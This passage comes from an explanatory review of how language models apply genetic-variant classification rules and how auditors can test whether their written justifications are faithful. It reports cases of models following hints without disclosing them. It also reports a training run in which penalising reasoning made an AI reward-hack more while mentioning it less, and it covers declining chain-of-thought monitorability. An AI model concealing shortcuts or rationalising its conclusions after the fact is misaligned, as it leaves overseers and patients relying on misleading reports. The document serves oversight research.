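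Basharat and colleagues also checked whether each reason included the number that should support the call. A reason for PM2, for example, had to mention the variant's frequency. Gemini and GPT-4o did this more than 95% of the time and Claude about 42%. The check is useful because an auditor has nothing to look up when a reason lacks a number. But it can reject a sound reason that paraphrases the evidence and accept one whose number played no part in the decision, so the researchers call it a surface-level proxy for faithfulness.

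### Problems with the reference answers

The BS1 scores probably reflect a missing rule more than poor reasoning. Basharat and colleagues left all thresholds out of the prompt. That did little harm for BA1, because the 2015 guideline gives a threshold of 5%, which a model can learn from many sources. For BS1, the guideline only requires a frequency "greater than expected for disorder", and the benchmark's program used a range from 0.01% to 5%. If a model required at least 1%, it would reject BS1 for a variant with a frequency of 0.2% and be marked wrong, although the guideline doesn't settle the question.

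The paper's two explanations, a narrow frequency range and a shortage of variants that meet BS1, are unconvincing. The top of the range is 500 times the bottom, and all 20 "likely benign" variants must meet BS1 because no other rule in the program leads to that label.

The two PS1 scores are also a poor measure of reasoning, because the models lacked the evidence without the extra line and only had to copy the answer when the line was included. Claude's 0.08 on PS1 is still a real failure, since the prompt included an instruction to apply PS1 if the line contained "yes". Its score of 0.02 on BA1 is also a real failure.

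Two of the program's rules differ from current practice:

- PP3 applies if a variant's REVEL score is above 0.5, although supporting strength starts at 0.644 on ClinGen's calibrated scale. The models did not receive the REVEL score in any case.
- PS1 applies if the protein change matches one that ClinVar lists as pathogenic. The description does not exclude a match with the variant under assessment, so the program may count an earlier opinion about a variant as new evidence for it.

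A more serious fault is that 20 variants have the reference label "pathogenic" when the guideline supports at most "likely pathogenic". PS1, PM2 and PP3 are worth 4, 2 and 1 points, so no variant in the benchmark can score more than 7, and "pathogenic" requires 10. Under the 2015 table, one strong, one moderate and one supporting criterion also make a variant likely pathogenic. When GPT-4o had the PS1 line, it called about 80% of these 20 variants "likely pathogenic", as the guideline prescribes, and was marked wrong. Changing the 20 labels to "likely pathogenic" would raise its accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

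The "likely benign" labels do not follow the 2015 table either. The program assigns that label on BS1 alone, but the table also requires a supporting benign criterion, and the benchmark includes none. Under the point system, BS1 gives −4, which is likely benign. If the program works as the paper describes, a model that made every call correctly and then followed the 2015 table would match only 60 of the 100 reference labels, so Gemini's score of about 50% should be compared with a maximum of 60%.

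The program may also not work as described. According to the paper, a variant that meets PS1, PM2 and PP3 is likely pathogenic, while any other variant with strong pathogenic evidence and no benign evidence is pathogenic. Every variant too rare for BS1 and BA1 meets PM2 in this benchmark. The "pathogenic" variants would therefore meet PS1 and PM2 but not PP3, which is less evidence than for the "likely pathogenic" ones.

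GPT-4o called 72.5% of the "likely pathogenic" variants uncertain, but it called most of the "pathogenic" ones likely pathogenic. This would be odd if the first group had more evidence. The "likely pathogenic" variants may not have met PS1, in which case they would have 3 points and "uncertain" would be correct. An auditor would have to inspect the 100 reference records to find out.

### Reading papers under an expert panel's rules

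*CGBench*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, is a harder test, and it is fairer in an important respect because its prompts include the rules. For its two variant tasks, the model receives the full text of a paper, the variant, the disease, its mode of inheritance, and the relevant ClinGen panel's specification. The reference answers come from ClinGen's curators.

| Task | Cases scored | Best precision | Best recall | Best F1 |
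|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the criterion that the paper supports | 205 | 0.42 (o4-mini) | 0.52 (DeepSeek R1) | Not reported |
| Decide whether a given criterion is met | 242 | Not reported | 0.80 (GPT-4o) | 0.63 (GPT-4o) |
| Extract experiments that link a gene to a disease | 336 | 0.49 (GPT-4o) | 0.84 (o4-mini) | Not reported |

Eight models were tested on the variant tasks: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and o4-mini. Four of them were also tested on the gene task, which uses a separate ClinGen rulebook for deciding whether a gene causes a disease.

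A model can choose the wrong criterion in three ways. It can mistake evidence that a variant is harmful for evidence that it is benign, get the direction right but choose a criterion of the wrong default strength, or get both right but still choose the wrong criterion. The best precision was 0.86 for direction, 0.52 for direction and default strength together, and 0.42 for the exact criterion. The models did better than random choice, which scored 0.04 on the exact criterion, but more than half of their proposals were wrong. Showing 20 examples of earlier curations to GPT-4o raised its precision on the exact criterion from 0.38 to 0.48.

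High precision on direction is weak evidence that a model used the paper. To check for memorisation, the researchers replaced each paper with its database number, so that the model could not read it. GPT-4o's precision on direction hardly changed, from 0.86 to 0.84. For o4-mini it was higher without the paper (0.88) than with it (0.74), and was still 0.85 when the number belonged to a random paper. The model may have known the variant's reputation, or guessed that a variant in a genetics database was harmful. Precision on the exact criterion fell much more, from 0.38 to 0.15 for GPT-4o and from 0.42 to 0.24 for o4-mini, so it gives an auditor better evidence of whether a model used a paper.

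Models also did worse on curations that ClinGen published after November 2024, the training cutoff of the most recently trained model. GPT-4o's precision on the exact criterion was 0.39 for earlier curations and 0.27 for later ones. The later figure comes from a small group and has a standard error of 0.11, so the drop could be due to chance.

Some of the errors may be due to missing evidence, because the benchmark leaves out figures and supplementary files, where much of the data on individual variants appears. ClinGen's records seldom state which version of a specification the curators used, so the researchers chose the latest version published before each curation, which may not be the one the curators followed.

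### Relevant evidence and sufficient evidence

When deciding whether a criterion was met, the models did little better than if they had always answered "met", even though this task should be easier than choosing a criterion from a long list. The curators had judged the criterion met in 43% of the cases, so always answering "met" would give a precision of 0.43, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.61. GPT-4o, the best model, had an F1 of 0.63.

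Several models came close to that strategy. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 each answered "met" about two thirds of the time. GPT-4o recognised 80% of the criteria that were met, but only 44% of those that were not. Its Cohen's kappa with the curators, calculated from these rates, is about 0.23. GPT-4o-mini answered "met" in half the cases and had a slightly higher kappa of 0.25, although its F1 was lower, at 0.60. An auditor who compared the two by F1 alone would prefer GPT-4o, even though it accepted insufficient evidence more often.

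A plausible explanation is that the models treated relevant evidence as sufficient. A paper may describe an experiment on the right variant, with a result in the right direction, but lack the controls the panel requires. Such a paper is relevant to PS3 but does not meet it. Ten examples raised GPT-4o's F1 only from 0.63 to 0.66, and 20 or 30 brought no further improvement.

Accepting too much evidence can quickly distort a classification. If GPT-4o checked three unmet criteria and made independent errors at the rate in this test, it would wrongly accept at least one 91% of the time. Its error rate should be lower in ordinary use, because many of ClinGen's "not met" cases are probably close ones, where curators considered a particular paper and decided it fell short. An auditor would still want close cases in a test, since easy ones would hide the model's tendency to accept too much.

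The models showed the same tendency in the gene task. The curators recorded an average of 1.3 pieces of experimental evidence per paper, while the four models extracted between 2.3 and 3.4. ClinGen's rules for genes give each type of experiment a default score, which a curator may raise or lower. The best model, o4-mini, agreed with the curators on whether to raise, lower or keep the score in 44.5% of the cases where it had identified the right type of experiment.

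A model can also choose the right criterion but explain the choice wrongly. When a model had chosen the right criterion, the researchers asked another language model whether the explanation used the same evidence as the curator's and reached the same conclusion. Agreement ranged from 49% for GPT-4o without examples to 70% for GPT-4o with 30 examples. These figures are approximate, because the judging model's verdicts had an F1 of only 0.74 against a manual review of 40 explanations. The researchers also suspect that examples raised agreement partly by teaching the models the curators' style. An explanation that differs from the curator's may still be valid, but an auditor who checked only the criterion would miss many cases that needed a closer look.

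### Direction and strength of experimental evidence

In 2026, two studies tested language models on the criteria for laboratory experiments, PS3 (damage) and BS3 (no damage). *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining*, from April, used 466 pairs, each a variant and a paper that ClinGen's curators had cited for it. The model first had to find the variant in the paper, which is difficult because authors name the same variant in different ways. It then had to decide whether the experiments showed damage and how strong the evidence was. It could also answer "not clear". The counts and kappas in the table are calculated from the study's percentages.

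| Result | gpt-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Variant found in the paper | 339 | 323 |
| Gave a direction | 337 | 296 |
| Correct direction | 312 | 285 |
| F1 for PS3 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| BS3 cases recognised | 13 of 35 | 24 of 29 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Correct strength, where the model gave an answer | 36% | 34% |

Both F1 scores are high mainly because about nine in ten cases were PS3. A model that always answered PS3 would score about 0.95. Kappa shows the difference between the models much better. gpt-4o-mini usually reported damage when an experiment had found none, while o4-mini recognised most such experiments and more often declined to answer.

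If unanswered cases count as failures, o4-mini found the correct direction for 61% of the 466 pairs and gpt-4o-mini for 67%. Declining to answer is often the right choice, because attaching an experiment to the wrong variant could mislead a doctor. But a laboratory that relied on o4-mini would have to read more than a third of the papers itself.

Both models chose the right strength from the four grades only about a third of the time. Grading errors have a large effect on labels. For example, a variant with PM2 and PP3 at supporting strength and PS3 at strong has 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 points and is likely pathogenic. If the model grades PS3 as moderate, the total is 4 and the variant is uncertain.

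The strength scores may understate what the models can do because the reference answers have weaknesses. A language model extracted them from the curators' comments and may have made mistakes. They also apply to the variant as a whole, so a panel could have based its grade on several papers when the model saw only one. The study's rules for combining papers require at least two that agree before the evidence counts as strong. The prompt also used ClinGen's general recommendations, while many panels set strengths by gene-specific rules, such as the activity thresholds for *TP53*.

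*VarLitBench and VarLitAgent for Benchmarking and Automating LLM-Assisted Functional Evidence Curation*, presented at ICML 2026, tested the same two OpenAI models along with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For direction, o4-mini again had the highest F1, at 0.979. A judging model rated the Claude models' summaries closest to the curators' own, but all four models still had difficulty grading strength.

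The models were also useful for finding papers. Given only an abstract, they recognised between 87% and 90% of the papers that reported relevant experiments. In the April study, they also accepted 35% to 41% of the papers that curators had not cited for such experiments. That is acceptable for a first search, because an extra paper only adds some reading time, while missing a paper could mean missing the decisive experiment.

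### Automated classifiers

A laboratory needs a call on every relevant criterion and a label for the variant, so developers have built systems that combine these steps. Some of these systems make the calls without a language model. *Automating ACMG variant classifications with BIAS-2015 v2.1.1* (Eisenhart, Brickey and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that applies 19 of the 28 criteria by fixed rules. Its developers tested it on 8,703 variants from ClinGen's panels. It recognised 74.0% of the pathogenic and likely pathogenic variants and 80.2% of the benign and likely benign ones, compared with 64.3% and 53.9% for an older program, InterVar. BIAS-2015 classifies 1,327 variants per second.

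These figures are probably optimistic, because the developers adjusted the program's thresholds on the same ClinGen variants. The program also includes PP5, which ClinGen has advised laboratories to stop using, and can treat an expert panel's ClinVar label as sufficient evidence by itself. Since expert panels had classified all the test variants, an auditor should confirm that this rule was off during the test.

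Fixed code makes the same call every time, but its rule may differ from the guideline's. BIAS-2015 sets the strength of PS3 by counting publications that an automated text search has linked to the variant, so five papers that merely mention a variant could count for more than one well-controlled experiment. The program can also apply PS4, the criterion for variants more common in patients than in other people, to a variant because it has fewer than five copies in a population database. That is evidence of rarity, which PM2 already covers, so a variant could earn 2 points for PM2 and another for PS4 from nearly the same fact. An auditor can find such errors by reading the rules, which is much harder with a language model.

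Other systems use language models for the criteria that depend on papers. One is AI-CURA, which was described in *Science Translational Medicine* and reported to perform on par with human experts. *DeepSeek as the paradigm shift in rare disease diagnosis*, a 2025 preprint, describes a similar system that may be an earlier version of AI-CURA. Its developers gave DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini-high a separate collection of reference knowledge for each criterion, along with carefully written prompts. DeepSeek R1 did better, with high sensitivity on the criteria that depend on papers and 100% specificity, meaning that it never accepted a criterion that did not apply. The preprint reports performance on par with human curators on 150 variants that ClinGen's experts had classified.

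In *CGBench*, by contrast, DeepSeek R1 rejected only 43% of the criteria that were not met. Separate knowledge for each criterion could explain part of the improvement, since the model no longer has to find the relevant rule in a long specification. But the two tests used different cases, and the preprint's may have been easier. A perfect score is also hard to interpret without the number of cases. A model that correctly rejects 20 out of 20 criteria could still have a true error rate as high as 14%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. The claim of parity needs similar care, because specialists often disagree with each other and a model may have seen some of ClinGen's public labels in training.

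Papers on newer systems often report only outcomes. *AIVARI Agent* (Kang, Kim and colleagues) describes a 2026 system that decides which of a patient's variants a laboratory should report. On 300 clinical cases, it had a sensitivity of 0.905 for groups of related findings but a precision of only 0.351 for individual ones, so about two in three of its proposed findings did not match the reference. The published scores do not show whether these errors came from the population data, the reading of papers or the match with the patient's symptoms.

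Outcome results can still show that a system is useful. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) reports that experts used a reasoning model to re-examine 376 unsolved cases and found leads for 18 diagnoses. A good lead is valuable even if the model reached it by poor reasoning, because experts then check the evidence themselves. A laboratory that wants to accept the model's criterion calls without repeating the work also needs evidence that the calls are correct.

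### Dividing the work between model and code

The results suggest that a program, rather than a language model, should handle the parts of a criterion call that need only a lookup or a comparison. A program does these without error once someone has specified the rule.

| Part of the work | Best result, with year of publication | Suitable division |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a frequency with a well-known threshold | F1 of 0.98 (2025) | Code |
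| Apply a threshold missing from the prompt | F1 of 0.31 (2025) | Code, after a panel has set the threshold |
| Find the variant in a paper | 73% of pairs (2026) | Code lists the possible names, and the model searches for them |
| Tell whether an experiment showed damage | F1 of 0.98, kappa of 0.79 (2026) | Model, with a passage that a person can check |
| Choose the exact criterion | Precision of 0.48 with examples (2025) | Model proposes, and a person decides |
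| Decide whether evidence is sufficient | F1 of 0.66 with examples, against 0.61 for always answering "met" (2025) | Code for countable requirements, a person for the rest |
| Grade the strength of an experiment | 36% correct (2026) | Code, from facts that the model extracts |

The PS1 result in VariantBench shows how much such a division can change a score. When a program looked up the known variants and gave the models the answer, F1 rose from about 0 to about 1.00 for two of the three. The gain came from the program's database lookup, not from better reasoning by the models. In a working system, the program could record the call directly, which would also have prevented Claude's failure to copy it. Code can also compute the label from the calls.

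Strength grades could also improve if the model reported the facts and a program assigned the grade. The system in the April study already has the model record the type of experiment, the controls, the result and where each appears in the paper. One of its rules gives moderate strength to a validated experiment with at least 11 control variants (variants whose effects are already known). If the model reports 14 control variants and cites the table that lists them, a program can apply the rule and an auditor can check the count against the table. If the model writes only "moderate", the auditor has to read the whole paper to find out why. The system currently has the model assign the final grade, so its scores do not show how much this change would help.

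Some of these scores will also become outdated sooner than others. The newest models in the tests of individual criteria described here, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and today's models are considerably more capable. They may well read tables better and mistake relevant evidence for sufficient evidence less often, so a laboratory should repeat the tests with the model it intends to use. Greater capability will not correct errors caused by missing information, such as which BS1 threshold a benchmark's designers chose or a family history held only in another laboratory's files.

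Dividing the work between the model and the program does not remove every error. If the model counts 14 control variants but three came from a different experiment, the program still assigns the right grade, moderate strength, because the correct count of 11 just meets the minimum. If four did, the correct count is 10 and the grade is wrong. The program also cannot decide whether the experiment reflects how the disease arises. A person has to judge that, and the model can help by finding the relevant passages.

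## Whether a written justification shows how the model decided

A model can cite a real passage that supports its criterion call even if it made the call for another reason. For example, it can settle on a label first and then choose criteria that add up to it. In the earlier example, a variant has PM2 and PP3 at supporting strength and one experiment that showed damage. It is uncertain if PS3 is moderate and likely pathogenic if PS3 is strong. A model that has memorized the variant as likely pathogenic can reach that label by grading the experiment as strong, even if it deserves only moderate strength. The completed form then contains real evidence, a genuine citation and a correct sum, and is the same form that a model would produce if it had read the paper first and judged the experiment strong on its merits.

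An auditor cannot tell these two forms apart by reading them, but can change the evidence and see which decisions change. Researchers have often run such experiments with exam questions, but hardly ever with a rulebook.

### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers test whether a model discloses an influence on its answer by asking a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They used six kinds of hints and took multiple-choice questions from two standard collections of academic and science questions.

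*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same kinds of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. These rates are approximate because it is hard to decide what counts as an acknowledgment. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

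A laboratory usually sees the completed form but not the reasoning that came before it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, therefore took 10,506 cases in which a model had chosen the wrong option that a hint suggested, and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
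| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have found no trace of the hint in two thirds of the cases. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest rate in the first study, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 92.5% of its cases. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned the hint.

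The word search can produce false matches because some of its keywords, such as "source" and "pattern", can appear for reasons unrelated to the hint. The study also counted every answer that matched the hint's wrong option, which may include mistakes the model would have made without the hint.

A professor's opinion was the hint most like a laboratory's verdict on a variant. When models followed it, their reasoning mentioned the professor or a related word in 97.5% of cases. But in the first study, a judging model found that the reasoning acknowledged the professor's influence in only 53.9% of such cases. Reasoning can mention an opinion without acknowledging its influence, which may explain part of the difference.

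Models may acknowledge correct hints even less often. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A correct database verdict is a helpful hint, so if the same pattern holds for variants, a model would be least likely to disclose the verdict when its label is right. Outcome scoring would not reveal the problem either.

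Dhoot tested 11 models and found that they often followed simple hints without saying so, but seldom did this with hints that required a calculation. A database entry that reads "pathogenic" requires no calculation, so a model may follow it without saying so.

### How much explanations reveal

Explanations can be incomplete and still carry useful information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much they help an observer predict what a model will do next. They turned records on subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover into yes-or-no questions, and paired each with a similar record that differed in at most two features. A second model then predicted the first model's answer to the paired question, once with the first model's explanation and once without it. The measure is

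gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors, so the gain is 33% (0.10 / 0.30). Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations that other models wrote for the same answers helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

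However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women. Its explanation was that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. But when the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

An auditor might use another language model to look for bad explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) had models review their own reasoning in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 cases in which people had confirmed a clearly illogical step that the model had not acknowledged, but it also raised 40 false alarms. Such a review could help an auditor decide which explanations a person should read first.

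A model that reviews another model's work can also miss most of the errors. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a jury of three OpenAI models grade analyses of security flaws in software. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. It marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, and graded many answers as partly correct. Under a stricter rubric that required quoted code for each condition of a flaw, the jury rejected nearly everything. Two people with the same material agreed moderately well with each other (kappa 0.56), but the jury agreed much less with either of them (about 0.15). An auditor who wants a model to grade the reasons on a classification form should first test it on forms that experts have graded.

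Explanations can mislead for several reasons, and each needs its own test. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match them as follows:

| Why the reasoning is misleading | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settled on the answer first and wrote the reasons afterwards | Add a cue that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
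| The model needs the written steps to reach the answer, but the words do not describe its computation | Alter or remove steps and check whether performance falls as expected |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Paraphrase the reasoning and check whether performance falls |

No leading developer publishes results for all three. The newest models' written reasoning may also be less informative. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect from what the model writes. The model can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and has more control over what its reasoning contains. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, although Argon's reasoning remains legible. *How AI systems are becoming harder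 to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a similar trend in the institute's own testing.

An audit should therefore not depend on access to readable reasoning. It can instead compare the completed forms for two evidence packets that differ in one respect.

### Changing one item of evidence

A rulebook suits this kind of test because it defines in advance which calls should change. The auditor first chooses the version of the rules and lists the expected changes. The auditor then runs the unchanged packet several times, because a model's calls can vary from run to run. Li and colleagues similarly ran a model twice before altering its internal activity. The two runs gave identical text, so the researchers could attribute later differences to the alteration.

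#### Moving a frequency across a threshold

The best packet for this test contains evidence that points both ways. Suppose a variant has a frequency of 4.9%, and a good experiment shows that it damages the protein. The specification sets the BS1 threshold at 1% and keeps BA1 at 5%. BS1 (−4 points) and a strong PS3 (4 points) cancel out, so the variant is uncertain. The test then has four steps:

1. Record every call, its strength, the total and the label.
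2. Change the frequency to 5.1% wherever it appears, including any carrier counts from which the model could work it out, and run the packet in a new session.
3. Check that BA1 now applies and that the label is benign. PS3 should still be strong, because the experiment has not changed.
4. Repeat the test with a move from 4.7% to 4.9%, which crosses no threshold and should change nothing.

If the model drops PS3 when the frequency reaches 5.1%, it has probably adjusted its reading of the experiment to suit the label. If BA1 does not change, the model may not be using the number at all. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gives some reason to expect the second result, because it found that four models trusted a source almost as much when its statistics were impossible as when they were valid, whether or not they reasoned in writing first. VariantBench's check that each reason contains the right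 number would not detect this failure.

BA1 determines the label without points, so the auditor should also test a threshold that changes the point total. Under the *TP53* rules, raising a frequency from 0.00002 to 0.00005 should remove PM2 and its 1 point. It should also remove PS4, which the rules allow only with PM2. Some prediction programs use frequency as an input, so their scores may change too. An auditor who had not listed these connections beforehand could mistake a correct change for a fault.

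#### Removing one item

Suppose the experiment in the opening example does deserve strong weight, so the variant has 6 points and is likely pathogenic. If the auditor removes the paper, PS3 should no longer apply and the total should fall to 2, which would make the variant's classification uncertain. PM2 and PP3 should stay the same.

To keep the same label, the model must make up the 4 points elsewhere, perhaps by raising PP3 or by adding PS4 without any patients to support it. It might instead keep PS3 and cite the missing paper from memory. The citation could be real, but the call would not follow from the packet. When two papers support the same call, the auditor should remove each one separately and then both together, because either may be enough alone.

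#### Adding a verdict that the rules forbid

ClinGen's advice against PP5 makes a third test possible. *Adaptation and validation of the ACMG/AMP variant classification framework* explains that the panel for *MYH7* removed PP5 and its benign counterpart because it wanted experts' conclusions to count only when the evidence came with them. An expert's conclusion given without evidence should therefore not change any classification.

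The auditor prepares three copies of a packet. One has no verdict, one adds that a laboratory classified the variant as pathogenic, and one adds that a laboratory classified it as benign. The verdict must concern the variant itself, because PS1 and PM5 legitimately use classifications of other variants. Borderline cases work best because a verdict could easily affect whether the model rates an experiment as moderate or strong evidence, but is unlikely to affect its judgment of whether a frequency exceeds 5%.

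If the calls move towards the added verdict, the model has broken the rules. A reader can catch the error if the form mentions the verdict. But if the form attributes the change only to the experiment, its justification is unfaithful, and only comparing the copies reveals this. The auditor needs a fairly large number of cases, because even if no calls shift in 50 independent cases, the true rate of shifts could be as high as about 6%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

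#### Which tests researchers have run

No published study appears to have run the frequency test or the forbidden-verdict test on ACMG/AMP criteria. *CGBench* ran a limited removal test by replacing papers with their database numbers, but it examined one call at a time, so it could not show whether a model compensated for the missing points elsewhere.

VariantBench changed one item by adding a line that gave the answer for PS1. The F1 scores of Gemini and GPT-4o on the other criteria hardly moved, which is mildly reassuring. But those criteria depended on numbers and left little room for adjustment, and an average score can stay the same when individual changes cancel out. The records of individual calls could show whether that happened, without any new runs.

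Passing all three tests would show that a model's calls respond to these changes as the rules require, but not how the model reached those calls. Methods that look inside a model do not yet show this either. When Li and colleagues suppressed a pattern of internal activity associated with identifying a security flaw, DeepSeek-14B changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with between 5 and 11 when they suppressed random patterns.

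### Making each call separately

A developer can also have the model judge each criterion in a new session, which makes it harder for the model to fit its calls to a label. A program gives the model the text of one criterion and the evidence for it. The model returns its call and the passage that supports it, without seeing any other call or the running total. The program saves each answer and adds the points after the last criterion.

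Studies of other tasks provide some evidence for both parts of this design. Young's *Lie to Me* cites Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who found that models gave more faithful reasoning when they split a question into smaller ones before answering. It also describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into code and a program computes the answer. The answer then actually comes from the code, but the method works only for questions that a model can translate into code, which include adding points but not judging an experiment's controls.

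For years, variant classification has used fixed rules to combine individual judgments about the evidence. The *ClinGen Pathogenicity Calculator* does this and records which rules and supporting data led to each label. In OtoVCE, the system for hearing-loss genes, Ye and colleagues use fixed code to apply 17 rules and combine their strengths, without using a language model at that stage.

If the program works correctly, the design guarantees that the label follows from the calls. The model cannot raise PS3 to make up a 2-point shortfall, because it is not given the total. An auditor can also rerun a single call without changing the others.

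Judging each criterion in a separate session does not guarantee that the judgments are right or that the stated reasons are faithful. The model may recognise the variant in every session and favour the same verdict each time. It would not know how many points that verdict needed, but several small upward errors could still change the label. The evidence can also reveal the verdict, for example if a paper's title calls the variant pathogenic. The developer could remove such phrases but not the variant's name, which the model needs to find the right row in a table. The forbidden-verdict test is therefore still useful, with the verdict added to the evidence for one criterion at a time.

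Separate sessions also create a problem where the rules connect criteria. A program can enforce a ban on using PS3 with full-strength PVS1 after the model has made both calls. It is harder to separate evidence that several criteria share, such as a medical history that matters for both PP4 and PS4. Fixed code does not remove overlap either. In OtoVCE, one rule uses a pathogenicity score from a language model trained on protein sequences, and another rule is PP3. If the predictions behind the two rules rely on similar information, the code may consistently count the same evidence twice.

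For criteria that require reading, a person can start from the saved passage. *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining*, which presents the open-source workflow AcmGENTIC, treats the strength the model proposes as a hypothesis for a curator to check.

An auditor could measure how much separation helps by having the model score the same packets twice, once filling in the whole form at once and once judging each criterion in a separate call. If the forms filled in at once have many totals of exactly 6 and few of 5, while the separate calls give a more even spread, the model has probably been fitting its criterion judgments to labels. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for ACMG/AMP criteria.

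### Penalties and rewards for written reasoning

Training a model to write better justifications can change what it writes without improving what it does. For example, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

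Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that over the course of training, words related to such hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

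The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems. But in a similar Google run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

Similar accidents have happened at Anthropic. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such accidents can make a model's deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional, and that later models may inherit the habit if developers train them on the affected reasoning. According to the same post, Anthropic did not rely much on monitoring written reasoning for the claims in its risk report.

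The same could happen to a model that fills in classification forms. If its developer penalizes justifications that mention a ClinVar verdict, the model can avoid the penalty either by ignoring the verdict or by using it without mentioning it. Similarly, if the developer rewards neat reasons that match the expected criteria, the model can earn the reward by choosing the label first and writing suitable reasons afterwards. Training with rubrics carries this risk if the rubric scores the explanation.

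Leaving the reasoning out of the reward does not guarantee disclosure either. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models in a way that led them to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. It is safer to reward the behaviour itself, such as making the same calls with and without a forbidden verdict. The auditor should then test with packets and verdicts that the developer did not use in training, since a model could learn to ignore one familiar sentence about ClinVar and still follow the same verdict when it is worded differently.

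## Two other rulebooks put to the same test

The difficulties in auditing criterion calls might be peculiar to genetics, so this section examines two medical rulebooks of a different design. Reviewers of medical research use RoB 2 (RoB stands for "risk of bias"), a set of branching questions without points, to judge whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its result. Doctors and pharmacists use the Naranjo scale, a points system without branches, to judge whether a drug caused a patient's reaction.

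### How RoB 2 works

Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, recommends RoB 2 for its reviews. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) explains the procedure. The reviewer assesses one numerical result of a trial in five domains: the randomisation process, deviations from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. In each domain, the reviewer answers signalling questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". An algorithm turns the answers into a proposed judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The worst domain normally determines the overall judgement, but reviewers may also choose "high" when several domains raise some concerns. They can override any proposed judgement if they give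 a reason.

The second domain, deviations from the intended treatment, causes the most trouble. Suppose patients in a trial know whether they are receiving a new nurse-led programme or usual care. Under the Cochrane (2019) guidance, assessors then judge whether anyone departed from the planned treatment because of the trial itself. This includes a patient who feels unlucky to be in the usual-care group and seeks the programme elsewhere, but not one who stops taking a drug because of its side effects, since that also happens outside trials.

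If the answer is "no" and the researchers analysed patients in their assigned groups, the risk is low. "No information" leads to a rating of "some concerns". "Yes" leads to high risk if the departures probably affected the outcome and were unbalanced between the groups. The whole domain depends on this answer, but the reviewer may have to infer it because trial reports do not always explain why patients departed from the plan.

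### Human agreement on RoB 2

Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, had four raters apply the tool to 70 trials. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.16 for the overall judgement. The tool's second domain has different questions depending on whether reviewers assess the effect of being assigned to a treatment or the effect of adhering to it. Kappa for this domain was 0.04, practically chance, for assignment and 0.21 for adherence.

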